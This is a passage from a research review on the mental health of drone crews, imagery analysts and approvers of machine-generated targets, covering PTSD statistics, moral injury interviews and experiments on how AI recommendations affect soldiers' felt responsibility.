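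In Air Force records up to June 2019, drone pilots were less likely than airmen in other jobs to receive a PTSD diagnosis, after adjustment for age, sex, race and number of deployments. Sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators, taken together, were 32 percent more likely to receive one.

The largest study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), followed the records of 678,548 enlisted Army soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. Clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the other soldiers. Part of this gap arose because the operators were younger, had served for less time and had scored higher on the military's aptitude test, all of which were associated with fewer diagnoses. After adjusting for these and other differences, Nelson and colleagues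 found that the operators' hazard of a diagnosis, roughly the chance of receiving one in any given month, was 34 percent lower.

Nelson and colleagues also found that operators were 35 percent less likely to take a PTSD screening questionnaire, but the 178 who took it scored about the same as other soldiers screened. Perhaps fewer operators had symptoms, so clinicians had less reason to screen them. Or operators with symptoms may not have reported them, to keep their jobs, and so avoided both the questionnaire and the diagnosis. Nelson and colleagues raise this second possibility but cannot confirm it or rule it out from their records.

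This study compared operators with the rest of the enlisted Army, from infantry to clerks. The researchers could adjust for how recently a soldier had deployed, but not for what happened during the deployment. Operators might therefore have a lower risk than soldiers who fought on the ground and a higher risk than soldiers who never saw any violence, and the average would not show this.

*Mental Health in Australian Defence Force Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Afghanistan* (Wallace, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compared Australian drone operators with all other Australians deployed to the Middle East between 2001 and 2014. Both groups answered questionnaires on returning home and again six months later. Both times, a slightly smaller share of operators had high distress or at least moderate PTSD symptoms. The operators differed from American Reaper crews in two important ways: their Heron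 drones carried no weapons, and they deployed to Afghanistan instead of driving home to their families after each shift.

A 2023 review led by Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher at Wayne State University, concluded, however, that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms in general than crews of crewed aircraft, Air Force Times reported. This need not contradict Otto and Webber, who counted what doctors had recorded, not what pilots felt.

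### The 2026 review of 14 studies

A 2026 review in BMJ Military Health covered 14 studies of drone operators from Britain, the United States, Australia, Italy and Israel. According to Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV*, a Vietnamese article based on a Telegraph report, between 25 and 37 percent of operators had severe emotional exhaustion and 13 to 16 percent had psychological distress. In the two studies that asked about suicidal thoughts, 4.4 and 8 percent of operators had them.

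These figures come secondhand, through two newspapers. The range for distress is puzzling because it excludes the results of both large Air Force surveys, about 20 percent in 2010 and 11 percent in 2012. The reviewers may have left those surveys out or measured distress differently, or the press may have simplified their result. The range for exhaustion fits better with the 29 percent in the early Air Force survey. The article gives no rate of suicidal thoughts among comparable troops, so it is hard to tell whether drone work contributed to such thoughts.

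The article also says that 70 percent of British operators had psychological symptoms that considerably impaired their work, 30 percent had symptoms related to PTSD, 20 percent had moderate depression and 10 percent had moderate or severe anxiety. All four figures appear to come from Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues (2019), in *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*. But they found no probable case of PTSD, and no higher risk than in other British military groups. A person can sleep badly and be irritable, both symptoms of PTSD, without coming close to having the disorder.

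### Why the figures differ

The share of American drone operators with PTSD varies about fourfold depending on how researchers count it.

| Share | What the researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 percent | Checklist score of 50 or more, online Air Force survey, 2012 | Chappelle and colleagues |
| 3.26 percent | A clinician's diagnosis, Army records, 2012–2014 | Nelson and colleagues |
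| 4.3 percent | Checklist score of 37 or more, Air Force survey | Wallace and Costello |
| 5 percent | Checklist score of 50 or more, paper Air Force survey, 2010 | Chappelle and colleagues |
| 6.2 percent | Symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, a later Air Force survey | Nelson and colleagues |

The same research group produced the 1.57 and 4.3 percent figures using the same checklist. Much of the gap probably comes from the lower cut-off, which includes people with moderate symptoms. Wallace and Costello think including them is right, because people with some symptoms of PTSD are more likely to develop the full disorder later.

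*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, miscopies the PTSD rate from Nelson and colleagues' study as 8.2 percent. The study reported 3.26 percent. The 8.2 percent figure matches the share of drone pilots with any mental health problem in Otto and Webber's study.

Anonymity probably affects reported rates as much as the cut-off does. According to Wallace and Costello, military personnel are two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder in an anonymous survey as in a health check that identifies them. Aircrew have a particular reason to hide symptoms, since a diagnosis can ground them. This may help explain why Air Force records contain fewer PTSD diagnoses for drone pilots than for the crew members who sit beside them.

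Official counts can be very low. In the year to March 2020, fewer than five British drone personnel had a first assessment for PTSD at the defence ministry's specialist clinics, according to a freedom of information reply cited in Irwin Mitchell's *Reaper Pilots*. Irwin Mitchell, a law firm that advises on military injury claims, has an interest in arguing that such counts miss people.

Anonymous surveys can be biased because people choose whether to answer. About half of the Air Force's drone crews did not answer a 2012 survey. If severe PTSD symptoms had been three times as common among them as among those who answered, the true rate would have been about 3.2 percent instead of the 1.57 percent found among respondents. But those who did not answer may just as well have been healthy and too busy to respond.

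The services also choose who does this work. Colonel Kent McDonald, one of the Air Force researchers, told NPR in 2011 that the Air Force looked for emotionally well-adjusted "family people". When researchers compare crews with the general population, this careful selection makes drone work look safer than it is. It matters less in comparisons with other pilots, whom the Air Force also selects carefully. Studies may also miss people who become ill and leave before they can be surveyed, or who become ill after the study ends. Nelson and colleagues followed soldiers for about two and a half years on average and acknowledge that they may have missed later cases. An army that staffs a target centre quickly may screen its approvers less carefully, which could leave them more vulnerable than drone crews.

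Drone units do very different jobs. Army drones mostly fly lower than the Air Force's and support particular ground units, so an operator may know the soldiers he sees wounded. Some drones carry no missiles. An early Air Force study of burnout, which Wallace and Costello describe, found more exhaustion and cynicism among crews of unarmed surveillance drones than among crews of armed ones. The surveillance crews also reported more stress from things like long hours, shift work and commuting.

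Most of the evidence concerns crews who flew large drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, often from another continent. Ukraine's drone operators work close to the front, where they are in danger themselves, and fly small explosive drones using a camera view. Ukraine's unmanned forces flew almost 357,000 combat missions in April 2026, but nobody has done a representative study of these crews' mental health, according to Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”. Cum remodelează dronele psihicul militarilor*, which relays an article by reserve officer Valentin Kovalski.

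### Why low rates do not settle the question

Most of these researchers measured PTSD, distress or burnout. For their 2017 review, Wallace and Costello searched for research on moral injury in drone operators and found none. Later studies have often covered the same topics. For example, *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress among U.S. Air Force* (2025) examines how worries about COVID-19 and work stress contributed to burnout and distress among drone personnel.

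The PTSD Checklist in the Air Force surveys follows an older edition of the American diagnostic manual. It covers reliving the event, avoidance and numbness, and heightened arousal, but not guilt or shame, which the current edition includes. A sensor operator who can't forgive himself for a strike that killed a child might barely sleep, feel cut off from other people and often lose his temper. If he rated those three symptoms 5 and the other fourteen 1, his total would be 29, well below both the usual cut-off of 50 and the lower one of 37. The survey would count him as not having PTSD, which may be correct, but it would not record his guilt.

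A soldier with severe moral injury would probably do worse on the distress questionnaire, but someone in the middle of a divorce could get the same score. The rate of high distress therefore gives only a rough upper limit on the rate of severe moral injury. If severe moral injury always produced high distress, no more than about 11 percent of the people who answered in 2012 could have had it at the time. The limit doesn't apply to people who didn't answer or had already left, or to people who are ashamed of what they did but carry on fairly normally.

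The best evidence against widespread moral injury in these surveys is that nobody named combat as a main source of stress. If killing had tormented many crew members, some would surely have mentioned it. But the researchers asked about stress at work and told crews that the results would help their leaders understand it, which encourages complaints about problems a commander can fix, such as shifts and staffing. Someone who is ashamed of a strike from two years ago may also find this month's long hours more stressful.

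McDonald described something close to moral injury in the NPR interview. He said that crews who kill someone, or watch someone die, rethink aspects of their lives, and he called this an "existential crisis". His team's questionnaires didn't cover this kind of crisis.

Xue and colleagues argue that operators often fall outside the definition of PTSD because they kill without being in danger. This is overstated, since the definition can cover what crews see on a screen at work. But they are right that the distress of someone who has killed in safety may centre on guilt.

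Researchers can measure moral injury in remote warfare. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a study of US intelligence personnel in which analysts who had seen more graphic events reported more symptoms of moral injury and traumatic stress. This is evidence for the witnessing theory, but it comes from analysts, not drone crews, and does not show how many of them were injured.

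The findings about exhaustion are probably the most applicable to approvers. Israel's target centre worked around the clock, and long hours and night shifts should wear people down whether they watch video or read names. The PTSD rates are less informative, because approvers who never see a strike probably don't meet the exposure requirement for a diagnosis. A survey of approvers that used the Air Force's questionnaires might well find exhaustion but few PTSD symptoms, and it would not show whether any of them had moral injury.

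### The study ordered by Congress

The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary of defense to carry out a broader study of how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone pilots and people who analyse combat imagery or carry out targeting assessments, according to Air Force Times. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* reports that the study must include civilian employees and that the Pentagon must give Congress the results in unclassified form. The researchers must compare drone personnel with aircrew who have flown in combat and with what the bill, as quoted by DefenseScoop, calls "personnel in non-flying combat roles".

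Georgia Butcher, an anthropologist who has studied drone personnel, told DefenseScoop that research of this kind on analysts was long overdue, since they take part in the decisions and work with the same information as the crew. The study could also cover some approvers. An officer who checks names proposed by software arguably carries out targeting assessments, although it isn't clear that the Pentagon will interpret the law that way.

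The study may not explain much about people who approve machine-generated targets. The act requires it to examine stressors including shift work, isolation, watching lethal operations remotely, and exposure to civilian casualties or traumatic images. The reported list does not include how many targets people approve, how long they have for each one, or whether they can realistically refuse. A single rate of harm for everyone who assesses targets would combine people who watch a house for days with people who spend seconds on a name. Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects the study to focus mainly on remote drone warfare in the years after September 11, 2001.

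The Pentagon must deliver its report by December 2026. As of early October, it did not appear to have published any results.

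## Which parts of remote killing cause guilt, and whether those who never fire feel it

Some researchers have interviewed drone crew members about particular strikes, because questionnaires about PTSD and exhaustion cannot show what, if anything, crews feel guilty about. The crews reacted most strongly when a strike went wrong or nearly did. The time they had spent watching the target beforehand made less difference than many writers on drones expected. Both findings matter for approvers, who can make mistakes without ever watching anyone.

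### What troubles the people who fire

Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown fighters and armed drones, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper pilots and sensor operators for a thesis at Air University. All of them had killed someone remotely, and they came from 13 squadrons across the United States. Because he found them through their squadrons, he probably missed people who had already left the job, perhaps because of what they had done.

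*Not Playing Around*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that about 74 percent of interviewees described an emotional reaction to their first strike, so about a quarter described none. The figure hardly changed with a person's previous job or combat experience. It covers any emotion, though, including relief or pride, and more than 20 percent of interviewees felt both good and bad about the same event. *Study Finds Drone Pilots, Crews React Emotionally To Conducting Drone Strikes*, in Task & Purpose, reported that pilots also told Campo they had a personal responsibility to use their weapons seriously. Someone can take responsibility for a killing in this sense without feeling guilty about it.

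Rates of reaction were highest after strikes in which friendly ground troops were in danger, or in which the weapon caused or nearly caused collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians or property). The near misses caused no such harm, so crew members may have been troubled by what they had almost done.

In another set of interviews, with 74 Predator and Reaper crew members, those who had seen a strike kill civilians were 1.91 times as likely to report a negative reaction as those who had not (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If 30 percent of those who had not seen civilians die reacted badly, the estimate would imply about 57 percent among those who had, but the interval would allow anything from 33 to 98 percent. Civilian deaths therefore probably make a bad reaction more likely, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

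In the same interviews, seeing unintended damage to things other than people raised the risk by almost exactly as much, 1.94 times. It seems odd that a wrecked building would trouble a crew as much as a dead civilian. Property damage and civilian deaths may often occur in the same strike, in which case the interviews cannot separate their effects. Or perhaps making a mistake troubles a crew almost regardless of what the mistake destroyed. If so, approvers could be at risk too, since they can make mistakes as easily as pilots.

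Dave Blair, a former Predator pilot, and Karen House, who counselled drone crews, think the camera matters more. Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox* quotes them on "cognitive combat intimacy", an attachment to a human target that depends on how sharp the image is and how long the crew watches. If they are right, high-definition video and long surveillance should make killing harder to live with.

Campo found that neither high-definition video nor tracking a target for a long time before killing him made much difference to how crews reacted. In the interviews with 74 crew members, too, neither familiarity with the target nor sharper video detectably changed the risk of a negative reaction.

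These results do not refute the witnessing theory. With so few people, a real difference could go unnoticed. If half of Campo's interviewees had tracked their target for a long time, a gap of ten percentage points between the two halves could well be chance. More importantly, everyone in both studies had watched a strike on video. The interviews suggest that an extra week of watching, or a sharper picture, adds little once someone has seen a person die, but they don't show what happens to someone who sees no picture at all.

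### What British crews remember

Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, had unusual access to the Royal Air Force's two Reaper squadrons. Between July 2016 and February 2018 he conducted 90 interviews, 45 with serving crew members, 21 with former ones and 24 with spouses and partners. He gives no percentages, but reports that a few people seemed unaffected, some were badly affected, and most were somewhere in between.

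One former crew member, whom Lee calls Ken, said he missed the thrill of planning and carrying out a strike, and his wife agreed that the work had barely affected him. Another described himself as "absolutely cold" when striking a human target. Two others had reached a point where they could no longer kill, even when the target was legal and the strike authorised. One of them, a sensor operator called Jake, had to choose which of two men to hit because one missile could not hit both, and asked himself what right he had to decide. He told Lee that he hated having killed people, and also hated that he now seemed able to live with it.

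Many crew members had watched their targets at home. A pilot described following one man for weeks, learning when he ate and when he drove to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children. After the strike, the crew stayed overhead while the family received the body. Like Enemark, Lee thinks such detail makes it harder to deny that the target is a person. But he distinguishes sadness from guilt. A crew member may feel professional satisfaction about a strike and still regret that a child has lost a father.

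Lee expects moral injury in three situations, although he warns that his examples cannot confirm it. In the first, crews watch something terrible and cannot stop it. A sensor operator called Simmo watched a prisoner's beheading 18 hours after he came back from a school trip with children. A pilot called Johnny was guarding soldiers when a bomb hidden under a puddle destroyed their vehicle. In the second, the watcher's own values are violated, and Lee's example is Jake's unease about killing. In the third, a crew follows every rule but causes harm it did not intend.

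Neither Simmo nor Johnny did anything wrong, but their feelings probably differ. Simmo's distress is likely to be mostly horror and helplessness. Johnny had the job of protecting those soldiers, so he might blame himself for missing the bomb. An approver with no video is unlikely to share Simmo's experience, but he could easily blame himself as Johnny might, because he too had a duty to notice something.

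Declining to strike can also trouble people. A crew member called Ross said the difficult times were when civilians were nearby and the crew had to leave a dangerous man free to hurt someone. Many crew members think of themselves as protectors, and a strike gives them a release that a cancelled strike does not. An approver who rejects a target may also feel guilty if he later learns that the man went on to kill.

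Wayne Phelps gathered a larger sample for his book *On Killing Remotely*, with 254 surveys and 50 in-person interviews. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing On Killing Remotely* (2022), 54 percent of respondents said they had killed more than 50 people, and only ten said they had killed nobody. The reviewer, Geoffrey Britzke, an Air Force officer who flew armed drones for five years, doubts that the sample represents drone crews in general. It was not random, and some squadrons kill often while others rarely do, so a few busy squadrons could account for the high figure. Britzke also thinks Phelps sides with the crews.

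Drawing on his own experience, Britzke writes that losing sleep to shift work and having an entire chain of command watch each decision may cause crews bigger problems than moral doubts about killing from another continent. Interviews with ten British pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators similarly identified intense scrutiny as a contributor to moral injury, along with traumatic images and poor psychological training.

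British evidence suggests that strikes, as well as long hours, contribute to drone crews' distress. In 2017, RAF medical officers found no more recorded mental illness among Reaper crews than in the rest of the armed forces, but crews and their families described heavier drinking, tiredness and unstable moods immediately before and after a strike, as Woolley reports. Long shifts alone would not explain that timing. In 2020, an independent medical expert group told ministers that prolonged surveillance followed by killing probably breached "normal ethical standards" and could lead to moral injury.

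### Who in the crew feels it

In Campo's research, sensor operators, who guide the missile onto the target, reported negative reactions to killing more often than the pilots who fire it. People who had joined drone units without first flying other aircraft, and people who had never deployed to a war zone, also reported more negative reactions. If more of the sensor operators belonged to these groups, their inexperience, rather than their role, might explain the difference.

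Preparation seems to matter a good deal. Crew members who felt psychologically unprepared to kill were more likely to react badly to their first killing, and former transport and reconnaissance pilots did worse than former fighter and bomber pilots. Lee noticed the same tendency in Britain, with exceptions. Fighter pilots know from early in training that they may have to kill, while transport pilots have less reason to expect it.

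An intelligence officer who approves machine-generated targets is more like the transport pilot. He may have trained to sort information and then found, within days of a war starting, that people died when he ticked a box. The finding about transport pilots is one of the most likely to apply to him, because it concerns what someone expected of his job and does not depend on video.

People in squadrons that did not usually socialise after a mission were also more than three times as likely to report a negative reaction to their first strike as people in squadrons that did. Campo's interviews do not show that socialising caused the difference, since happier squadrons may go out more. Phelps argues that sharing a killing among a crew eases the burden on each member. An approver shares the decision with a commander and a pilot but may never meet them.

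The third member of a Reaper crew, the mission intelligence coordinator, neither fires nor guides the weapon. A coordinator whom Lee calls Jamie gives the clearest account of guilt or something close to it. Jamie had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the Reaper force to make a positive difference. In his first strike, his crew acted on the best intelligence they had and destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives, but they also killed several civilians. They watched for hours as people removed the bodies. He told Lee that you never forget, and never want to.

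Jamie's case shows that someone can be deeply troubled by a killing without touching a weapon. But he is only one man, and unlike most approvers, he saw the bodies.

### Analysts who watch but never fire

Many more people watch drone video than fly drones. In the US Air Force, analysts at bases such as Langley in Virginia study footage, identify targets and assess strikes. Tennies, writing for Air University, explains that an analyst has to keep watching through rape, beheading or torture, because looking away could mean missing a critical detail. The analyst then reviews the footage again and writes an intelligence report on it. AP's *Far from the front lines, combat stress troubles Air Force intelligence units* describes analysts repeatedly reliving explosions and assessments of bombings.

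Analysts also help to decide who dies. Alan Ogle, a military psychologist, said in NPR's *The Warfare May Be Remote But The Trauma Is Real* (2017) that they make "critical life and death decisions". Lee cites Lieutenant Colonel Cameron Thurman, an Air Force doctor, who said that nearly one in five imagery analysts had witnessed a rape in the past year, and that some had seen more than 100 incidents of rape or torture.

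Analysts have two different reasons for distress. They see atrocities that other people commit, as Simmo did, and they contribute to their own side's strikes. CREST reported that analysts who saw more graphic events had more symptoms of moral injury, but this finding does not separate the two. If the atrocities account for most of the symptoms, the finding hardly applies to approvers. In surveys of Air Force intelligence personnel, analysts mostly blamed their stress on long hours, shift work, staff shortages and poor leadership, much as the drone crews did.

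An analyst's beliefs about the events may matter as much as what is on the screen. In *Remote Exposure to Traumatic Events and PTSD Symptoms Among U.S. Air Force*, Kelley, Bravo and colleagues treat morally injurious experiences as changing how strongly remote exposure leads to PTSD symptoms in intelligence personnel. On this view, two analysts could watch the same strike and be affected differently because only one believes it was wrong.

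The most direct evidence on which events lead to moral injury comes from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 380 people who worked with drones. The researchers asked how often each person had been exposed, remotely, to 16 types of combat event. They grouped these into events involving friendly forces, enemy forces, non-combatants, violent acts and weapons, plus events for which the person felt responsible. They used the Moral Injury Events Scale to measure moral injury from witnessing wrongs, committing them and suffering betrayal. They also asked how well colleagues and leaders supported each person.

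Exposure to these events was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as social support was. Events involving non-combatants and events for which people felt responsible had the largest effects. This agrees with the interviews, in which collateral damage mattered most. But these events were related most strongly to the score for witnessing wrongs and less strongly to the score for committing them.

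That result is puzzling, because one would expect a person who feels responsible for a death to report that he did something wrong. Perhaps crew members felt responsible for protecting people whom others harmed, as Johnny did. Perhaps they blamed the whole operation for the wrong and saw themselves as witnesses to it. Either way, the finding is hard to apply to approvers, because the strongest link concerns witnessing, which an officer with a list of names could hardly report on this scale.

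Support from leaders was related mainly to betrayal, partly by definition, since someone who feels betrayed by his leaders is unlikely to call them supportive. Leaders' support also changed how strongly events involving non-combatants affected people, though the pattern was complicated and support did not always help. Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses and found statistically significant interactions of this kind two to three times as often as chance would produce, so chance probably explains between a third and a half of them.

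The survey has other weaknesses. Someone who already feels guilty may remember more events, or feel responsible for more of them, so guilt could partly account for the answers about exposure. Colon Rivera and colleagues also suggest that people exposed to the worst events may have been more likely to leave, which would make the measured effects too small. The respondents were drone personnel, so the results apply to soldiers who approve targets only as far as the two jobs are alike.

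### From a video feed to a list of names

The table compares drone crews and video analysts with an approver who works as B. did, from a list and without video.

| Feature | Drone crew | Video analyst | Approver with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time watching the target | Up to weeks or months for an important target | Whole shifts of continuous video | None; about 20 seconds on a name, by B.'s account |
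| Sight of the aftermath | Often sees the body, the family and the funeral | Reviews the footage and writes a report | Usually none |
| Number of targets | One strike at a time, and many preparations end without a shot | Many events, including other people's violence | Dozens of names a day |
| Power to say no | Can refuse a shot, but few do | Can advise, but others decide | Can reject a name, but has little reason to reject any particular one |
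| Knowledge of errors | May see a civilian die as it happens | May find out when reviewing a strike | Knows that some names are wrong, but rarely which |

The evidence on time spent watching is the hardest to apply to soldiers who approve machine-generated targets. In interviews, Campo compared people who watched a lot with people who watched somewhat less, and B. falls below that range. If any watching does harm, B. has protection that no drone crew has. An Israeli analyst who studies a building for five hours, possibly on video, is much more like the people Campo interviewed. For that analyst, the finding suggests a sixth hour would make little difference.

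The effect of seeing the aftermath is harder to judge, because crews in these studies learned about civilian deaths by seeing them, and nobody has compared people who saw a death with people who only read about one. If crews are distressed by the mistake itself, reading about it might be enough to distress an approver, and crews' reactions to near misses and damaged property give this some support. An approver would be largely spared if the distress comes from seeing the dead. I expect a report of a particular death, with a name and a photograph, to trouble an approver less than watching it would, but more than a daily total does.

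Among the 74 crew members interviewed, those with more strikes behind them were no more likely to react badly. This does not show that an approver can safely sign thousands of names. Phelps's busiest respondents had killed more than 50 people over months or years, whereas someone who approves thirty names a day passes 50 on the second day. Not every name leads to a strike, but no study of drone crews covers numbers close to these. Approving so many names might numb people, or might overwhelm them when they eventually add up what they did.

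The crews' experience is more informative about refusal. About 4 percent of Campo's interviewees, four or five people, had at some point opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them tried to hide this from their leaders. So crews rarely refused, even with a clear view of the victim on video and an accepted right to hold fire. An approver can reject a name more quietly, since no missile is ready to launch. But he would need a reason to reject that name and not the next, and a recording of a male-sounding voice doesn't give him one.

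A crew member's refusal also means more to him afterwards. Jake knew exactly which men he had spared or killed. An approver who rejects three names out of thirty may have stopped three wrongful deaths or none, and will probably never know. He would find it hard to take comfort from having used his power well, or to be sure that he had misused it.

Drone crews and Lavender approvers differ most in what they know about their errors. When Jamie's crew killed civilians, he knew when it had happened and who had been in the vehicle. An approver using Lavender knows only that some of the names he approved are probably wrong. The research on drone crews does not cover guilt over such unidentified errors, because its subjects had particular deaths in mind.

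The two jobs become more alike once an error can be tied to a particular strike. The staff who approved the Minab strike know which building they approved and that children were inside it. The findings about civilian deaths and unprepared crews are therefore a reasonable guide to how these staff may be affected, even those who never saw the video.

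## Experiments on felt responsibility when a machine or a superior chooses

The drone crews whom Campo and Lee interviewed had fired a weapon, guided it or watched their own crew do so. Experimenters can put people in a position closer to an approver's, where a machine or a superior chooses first, and change one feature at a time. People in these experiments feel somewhat less responsible when a machine advises them, but still rate themselves near the responsible end of the scale. The experiments end long before lasting guilt could develop.

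### Ways of measuring felt responsibility

The most direct way to measure felt responsibility is to ask participants about it. At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, Adriana Salatino's team has them mark a scale from −100 (not responsible at all) to 100 (fully responsible). Participants may adjust their answers to look good, and they may understand the question differently. Devitt lists several kinds of responsibility, including having caused something, being answerable for it and having had a duty to do something about it. A cadet who marks 60 could mean that the software did part of the work, that he deserves only some of the blame, or that checking was not entirely his job.

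*Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure* describes a simulated obedience task in which participants rated their guilt. One group did harm under orders, and another could choose between causing the harm and only watching it. The second group chose to cause it in 17 percent of cases. This makes the two groups' guilt hard to compare, since the few who choose to do harm may differ from people who are told to do it. Those who could choose still rated how coerced they felt at 4.29 for harmful actions, compared with 6.49 for those under orders and about 1 for harmless actions. An approver with a formal right to reject targets might likewise feel that he had little choice.

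A less direct method relies on how people judge time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap in milliseconds. People judge the gap to be shorter when they choose to press the key than when something makes them press it, such as a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Few participants would guess what their estimates reveal, so they can't easily adjust them to look good. But the estimate concerns only a key press and a tone, and it doesn't measure how bad the person feels about the result.

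### Acting under orders and giving them

Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has used this method to study obedience. In an early experiment, one volunteer could give another a painful electric shock to earn more money. Sometimes the volunteer chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter gave an order. Each key press set off a tone, whether or not it delivered a shock. Volunteers judged the gap between the press and the tone to be longer under orders, which suggests they felt less like the cause of what they did.

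Volunteers in Caspar's experiments took turns at both roles, so they may have thought it fair to shock someone who could shock them back. Soldiers who approve targets don't trade places with the people they target. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* repeated the experiment over online meetings with participants who were never victims, and orders still lengthened their estimates of the time between an action and its result.

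Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) gave the task to soldiers in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. They first compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students, then compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. They measured each estimate in standard deviations from the person's own average. Civilians averaged −0.17 when choosing freely and 0.11 under orders, and senior cadets averaged −0.13 and 0.09. Orders made no reliable difference for junior cadets or privates.

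Caspar and colleagues conclude that working in a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may strengthen it. Their time estimates cannot establish the first point because the researchers subtracted each person's own average. A private who always felt in control would score close to zero in both conditions, and so would one who never did. Orders may have changed little for privates because they always felt like the cause of their actions or because they seldom did. Brain recordings partly support the researchers' interpretation, since the privates' response to the tone was weaker than the senior cadets' in both conditions. But the recordings showed no overall difference between junior cadets and civilians.

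The researchers doubted that the military simply keeps people with a strong sense of agency, because junior cadets who stayed in the military showed a weaker one than those who left. If rank does matter, a conscript checking names may feel less agency over a strike than the officer above him, even when both could refuse.

An approver also resembles someone who gives orders, because he never drops the bomb himself. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of participants gave another person what they believed were dangerous shocks. When someone else carried out the punishment, 92.5 percent went along. *Only giving orders?*, which cites that result, reports that people who gave commands had a reduced sense of agency whether or not the outcome was harmful, so horror at the victim's pain cannot be the whole explanation.

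An approver is most like someone in the middle of a chain of command. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues studied this position in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), in experiments where participants could command a human or a robot to deliver shocks. In a later brain-scanning study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), Caspar and her co-workers had civilians and officer cadets either give a mild shock themselves or act as a commander. Participants sometimes chose freely and sometimes followed orders, and following orders weakened their sense of agency in both roles. A commander under orders is a fair model of an approver, although the commander's orders came from a person rather than software.

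### When a machine gives the advice

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) replaced the superior with a machine. They tested 31 Belgian cadets in the role of drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid showing allied troops and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but attacking sometimes risked killing nearby allies. With 20 allies at a 40 percent risk, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was better. In the hard cases, cadets attacked 54 percent of the time.

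The cadets completed one block of trials with basic visual help, one with a scale showing the risk to allies, and one in which the system recommended whether to attack. After each block they rated their responsibility for their decisions. The average rating fell from 84 with basic help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even 59 is almost four-fifths of the way up the rating scale, which starts at −100. The cadets more often made the choice that saved the most allies when the system recommended an action than when it only displayed the risk, so some of them may have felt less responsible because the machine had actually helped.

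The cadets' time estimates changed with the difficulty of the choice but not with the amount of machine support. The real gap averaged 500 milliseconds, and cadets judged it to be about 381 in the hard cases and 353 in the easy ones. The longer estimates in the hard cases imply that cadets felt less agency when lives were at stake, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Their next paper, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), found the opposite. Cadets again played drone operators, this time weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, either without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. Their time estimates implied more agency in those cases, but they reported less responsibility with both AIs. Because time estimates have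 pointed in opposite directions in similar tasks, they are a poor basis for predicting how approvers will feel. The drop in stated responsibility seems more reliable. It also occurred with the cautious AI, so it is probably not just an excuse for people who were urged to kill.

Approvers often work fast, and *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speed also affects felt responsibility. In the experiment, 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on each strike. They saw the details first and then, in some blocks, the AI's recommendation. Felt responsibility averaged 69.1 with AI and 75.2 without it. It averaged 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. In the morally difficult cases, time pressure lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3.

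These are small changes on a 200-point scale. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, which is longer than the generous limit in this experiment, but he lacked the relevant facts and could not investigate a man's life in that time. The participants had every relevant fact in front of them, and four seconds may be enough to read a simple scene. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how it feels to approve a target without the information needed to judge it.

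After each decision, participants saw an image of a good or bad outcome and then rated their responsibility. The published analysis does not compare the ratings after good and bad outcomes, a comparison that would have made the experiment more relevant to guilt.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, reports another experiment in which cadets and officers played drone operators. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, and participants were more likely to follow wrong advice when AI assisted them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* also examines this problem with simulated drone strikes. Participants in the preprint's experiment felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under time pressure. More hopefully, they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake. An obvious error may remind people that the decision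 is theirs. B. received few such reminders, because a civilian whom Lavender had marked by mistake looked like any other man on the list.

### Labels on a screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested a simpler kind of assistance. Trainee officers had to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. They watched short videos of a person approaching with a rifle, another gun, a phone or a camera, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some videos carried imitation AI labels, and some of these labels were wrong. In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear videos, and a month later 27 others watched blurred ones.

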